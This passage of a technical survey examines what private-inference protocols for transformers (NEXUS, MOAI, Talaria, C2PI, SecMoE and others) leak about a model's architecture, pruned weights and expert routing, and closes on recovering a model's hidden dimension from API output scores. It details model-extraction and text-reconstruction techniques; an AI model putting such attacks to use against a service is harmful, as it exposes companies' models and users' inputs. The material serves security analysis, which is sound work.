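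Unlike the firm, the eavesdropper doesn't know how many tokens went in. Suppose it can pick out the three array sizes from the BERT-base example. The feed-forward array is four times as large as the hidden state, so the feed-forward width is 4d whatever the input. The array of attention scores is twice as large as the hidden state, so the number of tokens is twice the width of a head. If heads are 64 wide, the text had 128 tokens and the model has d = 768 and 12 heads. But a text of 256 tokens and a model with d = 384 and three heads, each 128 wide, would produce the same sizes. The depth is 12 in both cases.

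Recording more traffic resolves this ambiguity. The hidden state always takes up a multiple of 8d bytes, and 8d is 6,144 for BERT-base. If the next text has 127 tokens, its hidden state is 780,288 bytes, and the largest number that divides both this and 786,432 is 6,144. The smaller model could explain both recordings only if both texts had an even number of tokens, which becomes less plausible with each additional text. Once the eavesdropper knows d, it can also calculate the length of each document the firm submits.

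This calculation assumes clean measurements. Real software splits messages into packets, adds headers and sometimes sends several arrays at once. The eavesdropper would also have to know or guess the protocol and the number format. No published experiment appears to have recovered an architecture from the traffic of a secure-computation protocol. Researchers may have seen little reason to try, since the architecture counts as public in these protocols and the test models are public anyway.

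The closest experiment used ordinary training spread over several computers. In *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, Dai, Guo and Wang connected three desktop machines and trained 20 image-recognition networks on them. Two machines computed updates to the weights and sent them, layer by layer, to the third. They found the boundaries between layers from runs of empty packets, then added up the sizes of the packets in between to get the size of each layer's weights. Their average error was about 1.5% for most arrays and less than one part in a million for the largest. It was about 70% for arrays of up to 500 bytes, where a few stray bytes make a big difference. In one network, they measured a 64-byte array as 105 bytes.

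Dai and colleagues report more than 90% accuracy in reconstructing the hyperparameters, using both traffic and the processors' power consumption. They read the power consumption every 50 microseconds, which required running a program on the same physical machine as the victim. They used these readings to determine whether a layer was convolutional or fully connected, with 97.7% accuracy, and to help identify activation functions. Someone who taps a cable between two companies has no power readings. However, an interactive inference protocol has separate rounds for each nonlinear function, so the traffic itself may provide some of the same information.

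Other experiments use federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send updates to a server instead of their data. In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tried to tell convolutional networks from recurrent ones, which process a sequence step by step. They trained classifiers on packet sizes, directions and timing from 16 recordings and tested them on 23 more. One classifier got all 23 right, and two others each got 22 right (95.7%).

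This is weak evidence that traffic reveals architecture. All the devices were simulated on a single computer, and the classifiers had only two answers to choose from. The convolutional networks also trained on images and the recurrent ones on a record of sunspots, so the classifiers could have detected a difference between the tasks instead. *FLARE* (2025) tested the same question on real Wi-Fi traffic and measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. It scored over 98% on familiar kinds of model and up to 91% when unfamiliar ones were included. *FLINT* (2026) examined the scheduling records of 5G networks, which anyone with a suitable radio receiver can decode. Simple measures of activity in these records were not enough to distinguish families of models, because different architectures can produce similar overall patterns.

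None of the federated-learning attacks tries to recover the hidden dimension or the number of attention heads. Secure inference would probably be an easier target, since its messages have fixed sizes and repeat from block to block. This is a guess based on the protocols' design, and only an experiment on recorded traffic could confirm it.

### What the masks keep out of the messages

These sizes don't reveal the weights, because models with the same architecture produce messages of the same lengths in the same order whatever their weights. The random masks make the contents of the messages useless to the client.

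The messages don't reveal the training data or the training recipe either. A client might guess something about training from the architecture, such as that a very wide model took a lot of computing power to train, but it can't find a learning rate or a training document in the traffic.

This protection depends on proper masks. Some faster hybrid schemes let the client decrypt the real outputs of a linear layer after the server has added a little noise and shuffled their order. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that this fails whenever the noise is small enough for the model to work correctly. With d + 1 queries, a client can exactly recover a summary of a layer with d inputs that doesn't depend on the order of the layer's outputs. For BERT-base, whose hidden dimension is 768, that would be 769 queries.

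A designer can also publish trained numbers on purpose. The LayerNorm procedure of Zhu and colleagues needs no rounds because each party multiplies its own share by a known scale, and their algorithm lists both the scale and the shift added afterwards as public. BERT-base learns 768 of each per LayerNorm, with two LayerNorms in each of its 12 blocks, so the client would receive 36,864 trained numbers, a tiny part of the 85 million. The server could probably keep them secret by applying the scale and shift itself once the values are back in encrypted form, though this would add one multiplication.

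Programming errors are harder to rule out. *Is MPC Secure?* describes a tool that searches secure-computation software for leaks of private data. The tool found leaks in 12 of 29 commonly used implementations in three major frameworks (CrypTen, TF-Encrypted and MP-SPDZ).

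## Protocols in which the client takes part in fewer layers

A client can measure a layer only if it helps to compute that layer. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces NEXUS and describes it as the first non-interactive protocol for transformers. For BERT-base on 128 tokens, the client and server exchange only an encrypted input and an encrypted result, 164 megabytes in all. BOLT, an interactive protocol, needs 59.61 gigabytes and 10,509 rounds of communication for the same task.

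With NEXUS or its successors THOR and MOAI, the law firm would have no rounds or intermediate arrays to measure, because the blocks, attention heads and activation function are all computed on the company's computers. But the firm still has to generate keys, put its text into the right format and wait for the answer, and each of these steps can reveal part of the architecture.

### Encryption parameters and bootstrapping

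The client generates the keys, so it has to know the encryption parameters. The two most important here are the ring degree N, which is twice the number of slots, and the modulus, which is a product of primes. Each prime provides one level, and multiplications use up the primes one at a time.

Without bootstrapping, the modulus must have enough levels for the whole network. In NEXUS, one block of BERT-base uses 68 levels: 20 for attention, 16 for each of the two LayerNorms and 16 for the feed-forward network. Twelve such blocks would need 816 levels, and the 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B would need 2,176. A client that received parameters for 816 levels and knew how many levels one block uses could divide to find the number of blocks. At about 50 bits per level, a modulus with 816 levels would also be over 40,000 bits long, compared with 1,763 bits in NEXUS. Zhu and colleagues point out that encryption-only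 systems often have to choose between a long chain of moduli and heavy use of bootstrapping. CryptoNets had a network small enough to run without bootstrapping, so its parameters gave the client clues about the architecture.

Bootstrapping starts with a ciphertext that has only its last prime left. Suppose that prime is 101 and the encrypted number is 37. The server reinterprets the ciphertext as one with the full modulus. This restores the levels but adds an unknown multiple of 101, so the ciphertext might now hold 37 + 3 × 101 = 340. To recover 37, the server computes the remainder after division by 101 under encryption, using a polynomial that approximates this operation. Evaluating the polynomial requires multiplications, which use 14 of the 35 levels in NEXUS and leave 21 for the network. The client supplies the necessary keys at the start and takes no part in bootstrapping.

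The server can refresh a ciphertext as often as it likes, so the encryption parameters only have to cover the longest stretch of computation between two refreshes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the same ring degree (65,536), modulus and schedule of levels for BERT-base, which has 12 blocks, and Llama-3-8B, which has 32, so the client can't tell the two models apart by these parameters. MOAI, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, also uses this ring degree, with a 1,743-bit modulus, and each refresh brings the ciphertext back to level 20 or 21 in both models. THOR uses the same ring degree.

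The client may still get clues from the parameters about which functions the model uses. In MOAI, an accurate softmax takes 20 levels: 8 for the exponential, 11 for the division and one for a final multiplication. MOAI adds a refresh in the middle to reduce the number of levels between refreshes. Powerformer, a system that replaces softmax and LayerNorm with simpler functions and retrains the model, has only 11 levels between refreshes. A client that receives parameters for 11 levels might therefore suspect that the company has replaced the usual functions. The company can prevent this by using the larger parameters for every model, though this makes inference somewhat slower.

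The starting level is a smaller leak. In MOAI, the first multiplication is at level 15 for BERT-base and level 17 for Llama-3-8B. If the client saves bandwidth by encrypting its input at exactly the level required, each ciphertext will be about two megabytes larger for Llama than for BERT. The client could avoid this by always encrypting at the highest level and letting the server discard the levels it doesn't need. NEXUS starts both models at level 21, so it doesn't have this leak.

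Bootstrapping takes 62% of NEXUS's running time on ordinary processors and 80% of MOAI's on an A100. A deep model can't run under encryption without bootstrapping, so hiding the model's depth adds no further running time.

### Rotation keys

The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot. To combine numbers in different slots, it first has to rotate one of the ciphertexts, which shifts all its numbers by the same number of places. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) explains that every distinct shift needs its own key. Making these keys requires the secret key, which only the client has, so the company has to tell the client which shifts to prepare for.

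The list of shifts can reveal the width of a layer. A simple method for multiplying an encrypted vector by an n × n matrix uses one shift for each diagonal of the matrix, and so needs about n keys. The baby-step giant-step method needs far fewer, because it builds each shift from a small one and a large one. For a width of 768, the server could request keys for shifts of 1 to 31 and for multiples of 32 up to 736, a total of 54 keys. The client can then work out the width by adding 32 to the largest shift. For a width of 1,024, the multiples would run up to 992.

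A standard set of keys hides this. Any shift is a sum of powers of two, so with 32,768 slots, 15 keys (for shifts of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 16,384) are enough for any model. The server can shift by 736 in four steps, because 736 = 512 + 128 + 64 + 32. This requires more rotations, which are among the slowest operations in CKKS.

Garimella and colleagues tested a row-by-row method whose only shifts are powers of two. It was up to 13.7 times slower than baby-step giant-step on the feed-forward layers they tried, and for Llama 3 it needed 24,579 rotations instead of 272. A company that wants to use the standard keys could instead keep baby-step giant-step and build each of the 272 rotations from at most 15 smaller ones. That would take at most 4,080 rotations, though the server would lose some of the shortcuts that make the original 272 fast. The company could also ask every client for one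 large set of keys that covers its widest model, which would require more storage and bandwidth rather than more computation.

Most of the shifts in NEXUS are already by powers of two. To add up the numbers in a vector, however, it first makes a copy shifted by the vector's length. A separate key for a shift of 768 would be an obvious clue to that length, but the server can avoid needing one by shifting by 512 and then by 256.

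In MOAI, the rotation keys for the transformer blocks don't reveal the hidden dimension. Its designers avoided rotations for speed, and softmax, LayerNorm and multiplications by weight matrices need none. The remaining rotations are in attention, where the shifts are multiples of N/(2m) and m is the number of tokens. For 128 tokens, they are multiples of 256, regardless of the hidden dimension. Bootstrapping also needs rotation keys, but its shifts depend on the encryption parameters.

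### Input format and preprocessing

MOAI avoids those rotations by putting each column of the input matrix into its own ciphertext. The number of columns is the hidden dimension, d, so the client sends 768 ciphertexts for BERT-base and 4,096 for Llama-3-8B, and learns d by counting them.

NEXUS packs its input more tightly, with up to 65,536 numbers in a ciphertext. A 128-token BERT-base input has 98,304 numbers and takes up two ciphertexts, as would any 128-token input with d between 513 and 1,024. But if the client prepares the vectors itself, it knows their length, so the tighter packing doesn't hide d.

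According to Garimella and colleagues, most private transformer systems assume that tokens have been converted to vectors before encryption starts. The conversion requires a lookup table, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. A client that held this table would know the hidden dimension, d, and would have 38.6 million of the model's 125 million weights, nearly a third. Garimella and colleagues argue that the client should instead send encrypted token IDs and the server should do the lookup under encryption. This would take more computation, but the client would need to know the vocabulary size and not the hidden dimension.

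NEXUS has another leak in an optional preparation phase, which makes multiplication more efficient when the client has many texts. The server encrypts a weight matrix under its own key and sends it to the client, which multiplies it by random numbers and returns the result. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, which fit into nine ciphertexts. The client has to unpack these ciphertexts into at least one per weight, so it must know both dimensions of the matrix.

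The procedure works only when the client has the layer's input unencrypted, which is true only of the first layer. The client would therefore learn the hidden dimension and the widths of the first queries, keys and values, but not the depth. The server has to send the encrypted weights only once per model, so a client that received weights a second time would know that the company had changed its model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues nevertheless say the goal of secure inference is for the client to learn nothing about the model except the results. That goal needs the same qualification as MiniONN's claim.

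The decrypted answer might also reveal a little about the computation, because CKKS results are slightly inexact and the error depends on what the server did. NEXUS returns a list with a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for every other word, so the client can measure the error as the distance from 0 or 1. The client would probably learn little about depth from this error, because in MOAI it grows over the first six or seven blocks and then levels off, and in NEXUS the final selection step adds more error. The server can hide the error by adding large enough random noise to the answer before returning it.

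### Running time

As in interactive protocols, the operations don't depend on what the text contains, so the running time depends on the model, the length of the input and the hardware. This protects the client's text, but it also lets the client learn about the model from the running time. On an Nvidia H200, MOAI takes an average of 141 seconds per text for BERT-base, or about 12 seconds per block. A client that knew the time per block could tell a 12-block model from a 24-block one.

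In practice, the client would need to know a lot about the company's equipment to estimate the model's size from the total time. A client that didn't know about the compiler that sped up THOR, for example, could misjudge the size by a factor of 24. The client also can't tell depth from width from the total time alone, since a deep, narrow model may take as long as a shallow, wide one.

The published times can also differ from what a client would experience. MOAI's 141 seconds is an average over 256 texts that share the same ciphertexts, so the whole batch would take about ten hours. A client with a single text would probably wait about as long, because an operation takes the same time however many of a ciphertext's slots are in use. NEXUS's 37 seconds for BERT-base on four A100s is also a batch average, and it is a sum of separately timed operations. Fan and colleagues and Zhang, Wang and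 colleagues both object that this sum omits the time spent converting between the formats that different steps require. Zhang, Wang and colleagues add that NEXUS's version of LayerNorm produces numbers too large for the encryption to handle when they use it in BERT-base.

A company can remove the timing leak by holding back every answer until a fixed deadline, as long as the deadline gives its slowest model time to finish. If the company also uses standard parameters and keys and does the token lookup itself, the client learns little more than an upper limit on the model's size.

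### Switching to unencrypted layers

In *C2PI*, a 2023 design for image classifiers, the client and server run only the early layers together, using an interactive protocol such as *Delphi*. The client then adds random noise to its share of the result and sends it to the server, which combines the two shares and runs the remaining layers without encryption. The client learns the architecture of only the early layers.

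The server decides where to switch by attacking its own model. It starts near the last layer and works backwards. At each layer, it trains a second network to reconstruct the input image from that layer's output, then compares the reconstruction with the original using SSIM, a measure of perceived similarity between images. A score below 0.3 usually means that the reconstruction is hard to recognise. The server stops at the first layer where the average score reaches the chosen threshold and puts the switch one layer later. It then checks how much the added noise reduces the model's accuracy, and moves the switch to later layers until the drop is below 2.5%.

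The client gives up a good deal of privacy, because the server sees the noisy output of the layer at the switch, everything it computes after that, and the final answer. A hospital acting as the client would reveal the diagnosis, even if nobody could reconstruct the scan. The protection of the input is also supported only by experiment, not by proof. On one set of images, the provisional switch would have been at layer 7.5 if tested against the weakest of three attacks, 8.5 against the next and 9 against the strongest (the halves stand for the ReLU after a layer). A better attack could later expose images that clients have already submitted, and the designers concede that new attacks may cast doubt on their current settings.

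The savings depend heavily on the threshold. The designers tested VGG16, an image classifier that has 16 layers with weights in its standard form, with Delphi and with Cheetah, a faster protocol from 2022 that shares its name with the system of Reagen and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.3, the switch comes after layer 9. Cheetah's time on a local network falls from 13.7 to 9.4 seconds, and its traffic falls from 180 to 72 megabytes. The largest gain is with Delphi on a long-distance connection, where time falls from 9,966 to 2,568 seconds. At the stricter threshold of 0.2, the switch comes after layer 13.5 and the savings nearly vanish. Cheetah then takes 14.4 seconds on the local network, which is slower than the 13.7 seconds it takes to run every layer under cryptography, although the paper lists it as a speed-up.

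A stricter threshold gives the client's input more privacy but hides less of the server's architecture. In the standard VGG16, a switch after layer 9 hides seven layers, while one after layer 13.5 hides only three.

Gazelle already hid filter sizes and strides in 2018, so it is hard to accept that *C2PI* is, as it claims, the first effort to protect part of a network's architecture. *C2PI* does go further in one respect, because it hides how many layers follow the switch as well as what they are.

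The method would hide much less of a language model's architecture. Transformer blocks usually repeat the same design, so a client that helps compute the first block learns the hidden dimension, the number of heads and the feed-forward width of all the others. Only the depth would stay hidden. The switch would also have to come late to protect the client's text. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to recover text from the unprotected internal vectors of Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. Their attack identified 98% to 99% of the tokens at layer 1, about 93% at layer 5 and about 84% at layer 10. They regard anything above 40% as enough for a plausible reconstruction.

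### Using trusted hardware

Huang and colleagues built Talaria to stop this attack. It moves the client's share of the work into a confidential virtual machine, a part of the company's cloud whose contents the processor hides from the company. The client checks the virtual machine's software remotely before sending any text. The company's ordinary graphics processors multiply by the weights, and the virtual machine performs every operation that doesn't use them, including softmax, normalisation and choosing the next token.

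The sealed machine masks each vector before sending it out. With single numbers, it might add a mask of 58 to a secret 7 and send 65. The graphics processor multiplies this by its weight of 3 and returns 195. The sealed machine subtracts 58 × 3 = 174, which the company has given it in advance, and gets 21. In this simple case it could divide 174 by 58 and find the weight. Talaria avoids this by building its masks from m basic vectors, where m is smaller than the hidden dimension d. The company multiplies only those m vectors by the weight matrix, and infinitely many matrices would give the same products.

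The same limit weakens the client's protection, because the masks don't cover every direction a vector can point. Huang and colleagues tested an attack on the uncovered part. With m set to half of d, their default, the attack recovered 1.2% of tokens from one set of prompts, compared with 97% without protection. The secrecy of the company's weights also depends on the seal, because a client that could read the unmasked vectors inside the machine could collect enough of them to solve for the weights.

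Talaria does not hide the architecture. In its formal model, the client's side sees the shapes of the arrays, and Huang and colleagues write that "the client may observe the computation pattern but not the parameters". They argue that the weight-free operations are largely standard and often public, and that hiding them would require heavy obfuscation or cryptography. Leaving the architecture visible is reasonable for Qwen or Llama, whose designs are public, but it would not satisfy a company that needs to keep its architecture from customers, which is one of the requirements Anthropic and Pattern Labs describe. The remote check makes the architecture even harder to hide, because a client that wants to know what the approved software does has to read it or trust someone who has.

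The times in this table come from different models and machines, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude.

| Design | What the client can learn about the architecture | What the design gives up | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | hidden dimension; shapes of the first layer's matrices if it uses the preparation phase; total time | speed | 37 s per text, BERT-base, four A100s, batch average without format conversions |
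| THOR | whatever the parameters, rotation keys and total time reveal | speed | 602 s per text, BERT-base, one A100 |
| MOAI | hidden dimension, from the number of input ciphertexts; total time | speed, especially for a single text | 141 s per text, BERT-base, one H200, average over 256 texts |
| C2PI | every layer up to the switch | the server sees the final answer and the noisy output at the switch | 9.4 s per image, VGG16 with Cheetah, local network |
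| Talaria | order of operations and array shapes | both sides must trust the hardware; masks cover only part of each vector | under 30 s for 100 tokens, Qwen3-8B |

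## Pruned weights and expert routing

In the protocols described so far, two models with the same architecture produce the same traffic whatever their weights. This is no longer true with pruning, in which a company sets a model's least useful weights to zero, usually after training, so that it can skip the multiplications by those weights. Which multiplications it can skip depends on what the model has learned.

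Sparsity, the share of weights that are zero, is therefore on the border between architecture and weights. By the retraining test, an engineer's decision to remove 90% of the weights counts as architecture, while the positions of the zeros belong with the weights. The number of zeros in each layer is a mixture of the two. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) uses a pruning method that starts from a person's chosen sparsity target for the whole network, then uses the trained weights to divide the zeros among the layers in the way that changes the layers' outputs least.

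### How much information the zeros carry

Suppose a company prunes a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix until 90% of its 16,777,216 weights are zero. The number of zeros could be anything from none to all of them, so it carries at most about 24 bits of information (2^24 = 16,777,216). The pattern carries far more. With a tenth of the weights left, each position carries up to

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits,

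and the whole matrix carries up to about 7.9 million bits, or roughly 1 megabyte. A client that learned the pattern would know 15.1 million of the weights exactly, since they are all zero. The other 1.7 million take up about 3.4 megabytes at 16 bits each, so the pattern can hold more than a fifth of the information in the pruned matrix. With 4-bit weights it can hold more than half.

The table extends this to a Llama-style model with 32 blocks, each with four matrices of this size and three of 4,096 × 11,008, for a total of 6.5 billion weights.

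| What the client learns | One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | All 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sparsity ratio | less than the count | at most 33 bits |
| Number of zeros in each matrix | at most 24 bits | at most 5,500 bits (0.7 KB) |
| Full pattern | up to 7.9 million bits (1 MB) | up to 3 billion bits (380 MB) |
| Structured pruning | smaller dimensions | smaller dimensions |

Structured pruning removes whole neurons instead of individual weights. If a company removed a quarter of BERT-base's feed-forward neurons, the client would see a width of 2,304 instead of 3,072. The client couldn't tell whether the company had pruned the model or designed it that way, and wouldn't learn which neurons were gone. Maheri and colleagues note that structured pruning can reduce accuracy significantly and often requires extensive fine-tuning, while removing individual weights preserves accuracy better.

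These figures are upper limits on the information revealed and don't measure harm. Rizomiliotis and colleagues could reveal most of a small classifier's weights without helping an imitator, so a megabyte of information about which weights are zero may help an imitator less than its size suggests.

### Who has to know where the zeros are

In a protocol based on homomorphic encryption, the server holds its weights unencrypted, so it could skip the zeros without telling the client. But each multiplication usually covers thousands of weights. In the diagonal method for multiplying by a matrix, each multiplication covers one diagonal, or 4,096 weights in this example. The server can skip that multiplication only if all 4,096 are zero. If the zeros are scattered at random, the chance of that is 0.9^4096, or about one in 10^187.

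MOAI's layout, with one ciphertext per column of the input, should work better because each multiplication involves a single weight. The server could skip multiplications by zero weights, and the client would notice only a shorter running time.

With secret-shared weights or garbled circuits, both parties take part in every step. They have to skip the same steps, so both must know something about the zero weights.

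### Proofs that get shorter with pruning

TeleSparse lets a company prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. It is not a private inference protocol, and the verifier already knows the input, but it has the same problem with zeros. Its security proof explicitly addresses the leak.

The company writes each multiplication as a table row where a weight times an input, plus the running total, equals the new running total. If the weight is zero, the total doesn't change, so the company can delete the row. The verifier's verification key contains commitments to the table's columns, which bind the company to the entries without revealing them. The key also reflects the table's size, so the verifier can estimate how many rows the company deleted.

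Maheri and colleagues therefore give the simulator the sparsity ratio. They use a single ratio in their theorem but one for each layer in the appendix proof. The simulator generates weights that produce the right answer, prunes them at random to match each layer's ratio, and commits to them. The forged key has the right size, and the commitments hide that the weights are wrong. So the verifier learns how many weights were pruned in each layer, but not which ones. These counts amount to less than a kilobyte of information, even for the Llama-style model.

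For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, removing half the weights cuts the prover's memory use from 120.2 to 60.7 gigabytes and its time from 564 to 368 seconds. Maheri and colleagues combine pruning with a technique they call teleportation, which rescales the weights to narrow the range of values entering each activation function, so the proof can use smaller lookup tables for these functions. The two techniques together cut memory by 66.8% to 39.8 gigabytes and time by 45.6% to 307 seconds. Accuracy falls from 67.9% to 67.2%.

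The paper's argument that teleportation leaks nothing more because it leaves the network's function unchanged is probably insufficient. The size of a lookup table depends on the range of values inside the trained network, and the table is part of the circuit that the verifier checks.

To hide the sparsity ratio, they suggest adding a random number of dummy rows that don't affect the result. The overhead would rise in proportion to the number of dummies, and hiding the ratio completely would require restoring every deleted row and losing the savings. The security proof would also need a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a noisy number can reveal. They leave this to future work and consider the ratio very unlikely to affect privacy.

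### Multiplying sparse matrices in secret

*Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Damie, Peter and colleagues, 2025) argues that some leak of this kind is unavoidable. If a protocol does less work on a sparser matrix, the amount of work reveals something about the sparsity, so hiding the sparsity completely requires treating every matrix as if it were full.

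The protocols of Damie and colleagues store a sparse matrix as a list of its nonzero entries, with the position and value of each entry secret-shared among several servers. The servers use sorting and shuffling procedures that reveal neither, but they do learn the number of nonzero entries in each row. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 4,096 numbers of about 12 bits, or at most 49,000 bits. This is about 2,000 times as much information as the total count and about 1/160 as much as the pattern. Damie and colleagues also propose three techniques to reduce what has to be public.

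In return, the protocols cut communication by a factor of up to 1,000. In one experiment, they used 60 gigabytes of memory where ordinary secure multiplication would have needed 19 terabytes. But Damie and colleagues designed them for data such as film ratings, where 99% or more of the entries are zero. A language model with half its weights pruned would gain much less, and the overhead of sorting might cancel the gain.

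Earlier two-party protocols may suit private inference better. They require one party to know the sparse matrix in unencrypted form. Damie and colleagues consider this too limiting for training on data from thousands of people, but in private inference with a pruned model, the server already knows the sparse weight matrix. These protocols also make public either the total number of nonzero entries or the number of rows or columns that contain any.

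### Skipping inactive neurons

Zeros also appear among the values a network computes. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, more than 90% of the ReLU outputs are zero for a typical input. The positions of these zeros change with every token, so they reveal something about the client's text as well as the weights.

*Comet* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up private inference by computing only the neurons it predicts will be active. At least two servers, which must not all collude, hold secret shares of both the model and the input, and a trusted third party supplies the random numbers. The user can act as one of the servers. Before each feed-forward layer, a small extra network predicts which neurons will be active and produces a secret-shared list with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The servers shuffle the list in an order none of them knows before revealing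 it. If the true list is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, they might see 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. They shuffle the weights in the same order and compute only the first and fourth neurons of the shuffled layer. *Comet* treats attention heads in the same way.

Each server therefore learns how many neurons and heads the predictor marks as active, but not which ones. The system is 1.87 to 2.63 times as fast as earlier ones, but it still takes 7 minutes to produce one token from a 512-token prompt with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Llama's activation function produces few exact zeros, so the model's owner first has to replace it with ReLU and fine-tune the model.

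The shuffle may protect less than the security proof suggests. Yan and colleagues save time by shuffling the weights only once, in advance. Each neuron therefore keeps the same shuffled position for every token, so a server can see when two tokens activate nearly the same neurons. A server that also submits its own texts could record their shuffled lists and compare them with another user's. Yan and colleagues give this kind of comparison as a reason to hide the positions. Their proof treats each revealed list as random, which is reasonable for a single list but not for a long series in the same order. A new order for every token would prevent the comparison, but the servers would have to exchange data as large as the weight matrices each time.

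The number of active neurons is a smaller leak, and Yan and colleagues know of no effective attack that uses it. They can hide it by randomly changing some zeros in the list to ones. This never drops a neuron marked as active, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. At their strongest privacy setting, the share of skipped neurons falls from 89% to just over 71%, and the speed-up over PUMA falls from 2.69x to 2.01x.

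### What the choice of experts reveals

A mixture-of-experts model skips whole feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of single neurons. The number of experts is part of the architecture, but which ones run depends on the token and on the router's trained weights.

*CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined the tenth layer of the language model DeepSeekMoE and found that experts 3 and 60 were especially active on mathematics problems but not on ordinary text. A server that observed this activity could guess that the client was asking about mathematics, and a client that observed it would learn how the model divides work among its experts.

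*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured this leak in a DNA model with 15.1 billion weights. The setting is unusual because the expert weights are public and the client runs the router itself, sending encrypted tokens to the servers that host the experts. The servers can't read the tokens but can count how many go to each expert. These counts alone were enough to pick the right organism out of 16 with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When the client padded every expert's batch to the size of the largest in the layer, accuracy fell to 8.9%, but the time for 1,024 tokens rose from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds.

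This is efficient because the client knows which expert each token needs. When the weights are private, the router is private too, and neither party may see its choices. The simplest solution is to run every expert on every token and multiply the unwanted results by zero. For QWenMoE, which uses 4 of its 60 experts per token, Zhou and colleagues estimate that this takes about 15 times the usual expert computation.

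Their own protocol gives every expert the same number of tokens. If the law firm sends 128 tokens to QWenMoE, the router makes 128 × 4 = 512 assignments, or about 8.5 per expert. With 9 places per expert, the parties compute 540 results instead of the 7,680 they would need to run every token through every expert. They fill empty places with dummy tokens and drop any tokens that don't fit. Dropping tokens at random reduced accuracy by up to 7%, so the protocol keeps the ones the router scored highest, without revealing which they are. It retained 99.2% of the original accuracy on average and ran 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast as running all the experts.

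The parties learn the number of places, which is the same for every input. Keeping that number fixed probably hurts some inputs more than others, though. A text full of mathematics would crowd experts 3 and 60 and lose more tokens than a varied text.

### Selecting an expert under encryption

*SecMoE* avoids dropping tokens by selecting the chosen expert's weights before using them. The two parties compute a secret-shared list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for each of the others. The client encrypts its share of the list, and the server adds its own. The server then multiplies each expert's weights by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. If three experts have weights 3, 5 and 8, and the list is 0, 1, 0, the server gets 0 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 8 = 5 in encrypted form, so it can't tell which expert the result came from. The server then needs to run only this encrypted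 expert.

The table compares this with BumbleBee, an earlier protocol, which runs every expert in this comparison. The tests used a small model, an eight-token input and a fast local network.

| Experts per layer | Traffic, all experts | Traffic, *SecMoE* | Time, all experts | Time, *SecMoE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.04 GB | 0.84 GB | 3.51 min | 2.04 min |
| 64 | 3.37 GB | 0.81 GB | 6.51 min | 2.23 min |
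| 128 | 5.81 GB | 0.82 GB | 9.76 min | 2.52 min |

The traffic barely changes with the number of experts, but the client still learns that number because it encrypts one entry per expert. To hide the number, a company would have to add dummy experts. *SecMoE* also selects only one expert per token, while a model like QWenMoE would need four selections. Multiplying encrypted tokens by encrypted weights is slower than multiplying them by unencrypted ones.

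*SecureRouter* (2026) applies the same idea to whole models. The parties choose a model from an encrypted pool without revealing the choice, then fetch its weights by oblivious transfer. If the models differ in size, the parties would also have to make them all take the same amount of work, or the traffic would reveal which one they picked.

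## What outputs and response times reveal without any protocol

Security proofs for private inference allow the client to learn anything that follows from the model's answers. A customer of an ordinary AI service gets the same answers without any cryptography, and can also time them. If that customer can already measure the hidden dimension of a company's model, a protocol that reveals it does the company no further harm.

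Software developers reach a model through an API, which lets their programs send prompts and receive answers. Some APIs also return the probability the model assigned to each token. These probabilities reveal more about the model's hidden dimension than the text does.

### Why output scores reveal the hidden dimension

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final vector of d numbers by a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than d. For example, the first 7-billion-parameter Llama has a hidden dimension d of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

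In a toy model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, the tokens' rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Final vector, which the customer can't see | Scores, which the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

The third list of scores is twice the first minus the second. Every later list will be a weighted sum of the first two, because the model has only two numbers to vary. The customer can conclude that d = 2 without knowing W or any of the final vectors. The number of independent lists is the rank of the matrix of scores, which can't exceed d and normally reaches it with enough varied prompts.

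Real models round their numbers, often to 16 bits, so no list is an exact mix of the others. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by computing the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. About d of them are large and the rest reflect only rounding, so the steepest drop from one value to the next gives an estimate of d. The method needs slightly more than d queries. Its estimate was off by at most one for five of six open models, and was exactly right for the 65-billion-weight Llama, at 8,192. For GPT-2 small, it found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

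The scores can also suggest whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the vector's average and so removes one dimension. A rank of 2,047 therefore suggests a 2,048-dimensional model with LayerNorm, although the measurement can be off by one.

APIs usually return log-probabilities instead of scores. Within one answer, every token's log-probability differs from its score by the same constant, so using log-probabilities adds at most one to the rank. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) includes an algorithm for finding the hidden dimension from full lists of log-probabilities.

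### The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models

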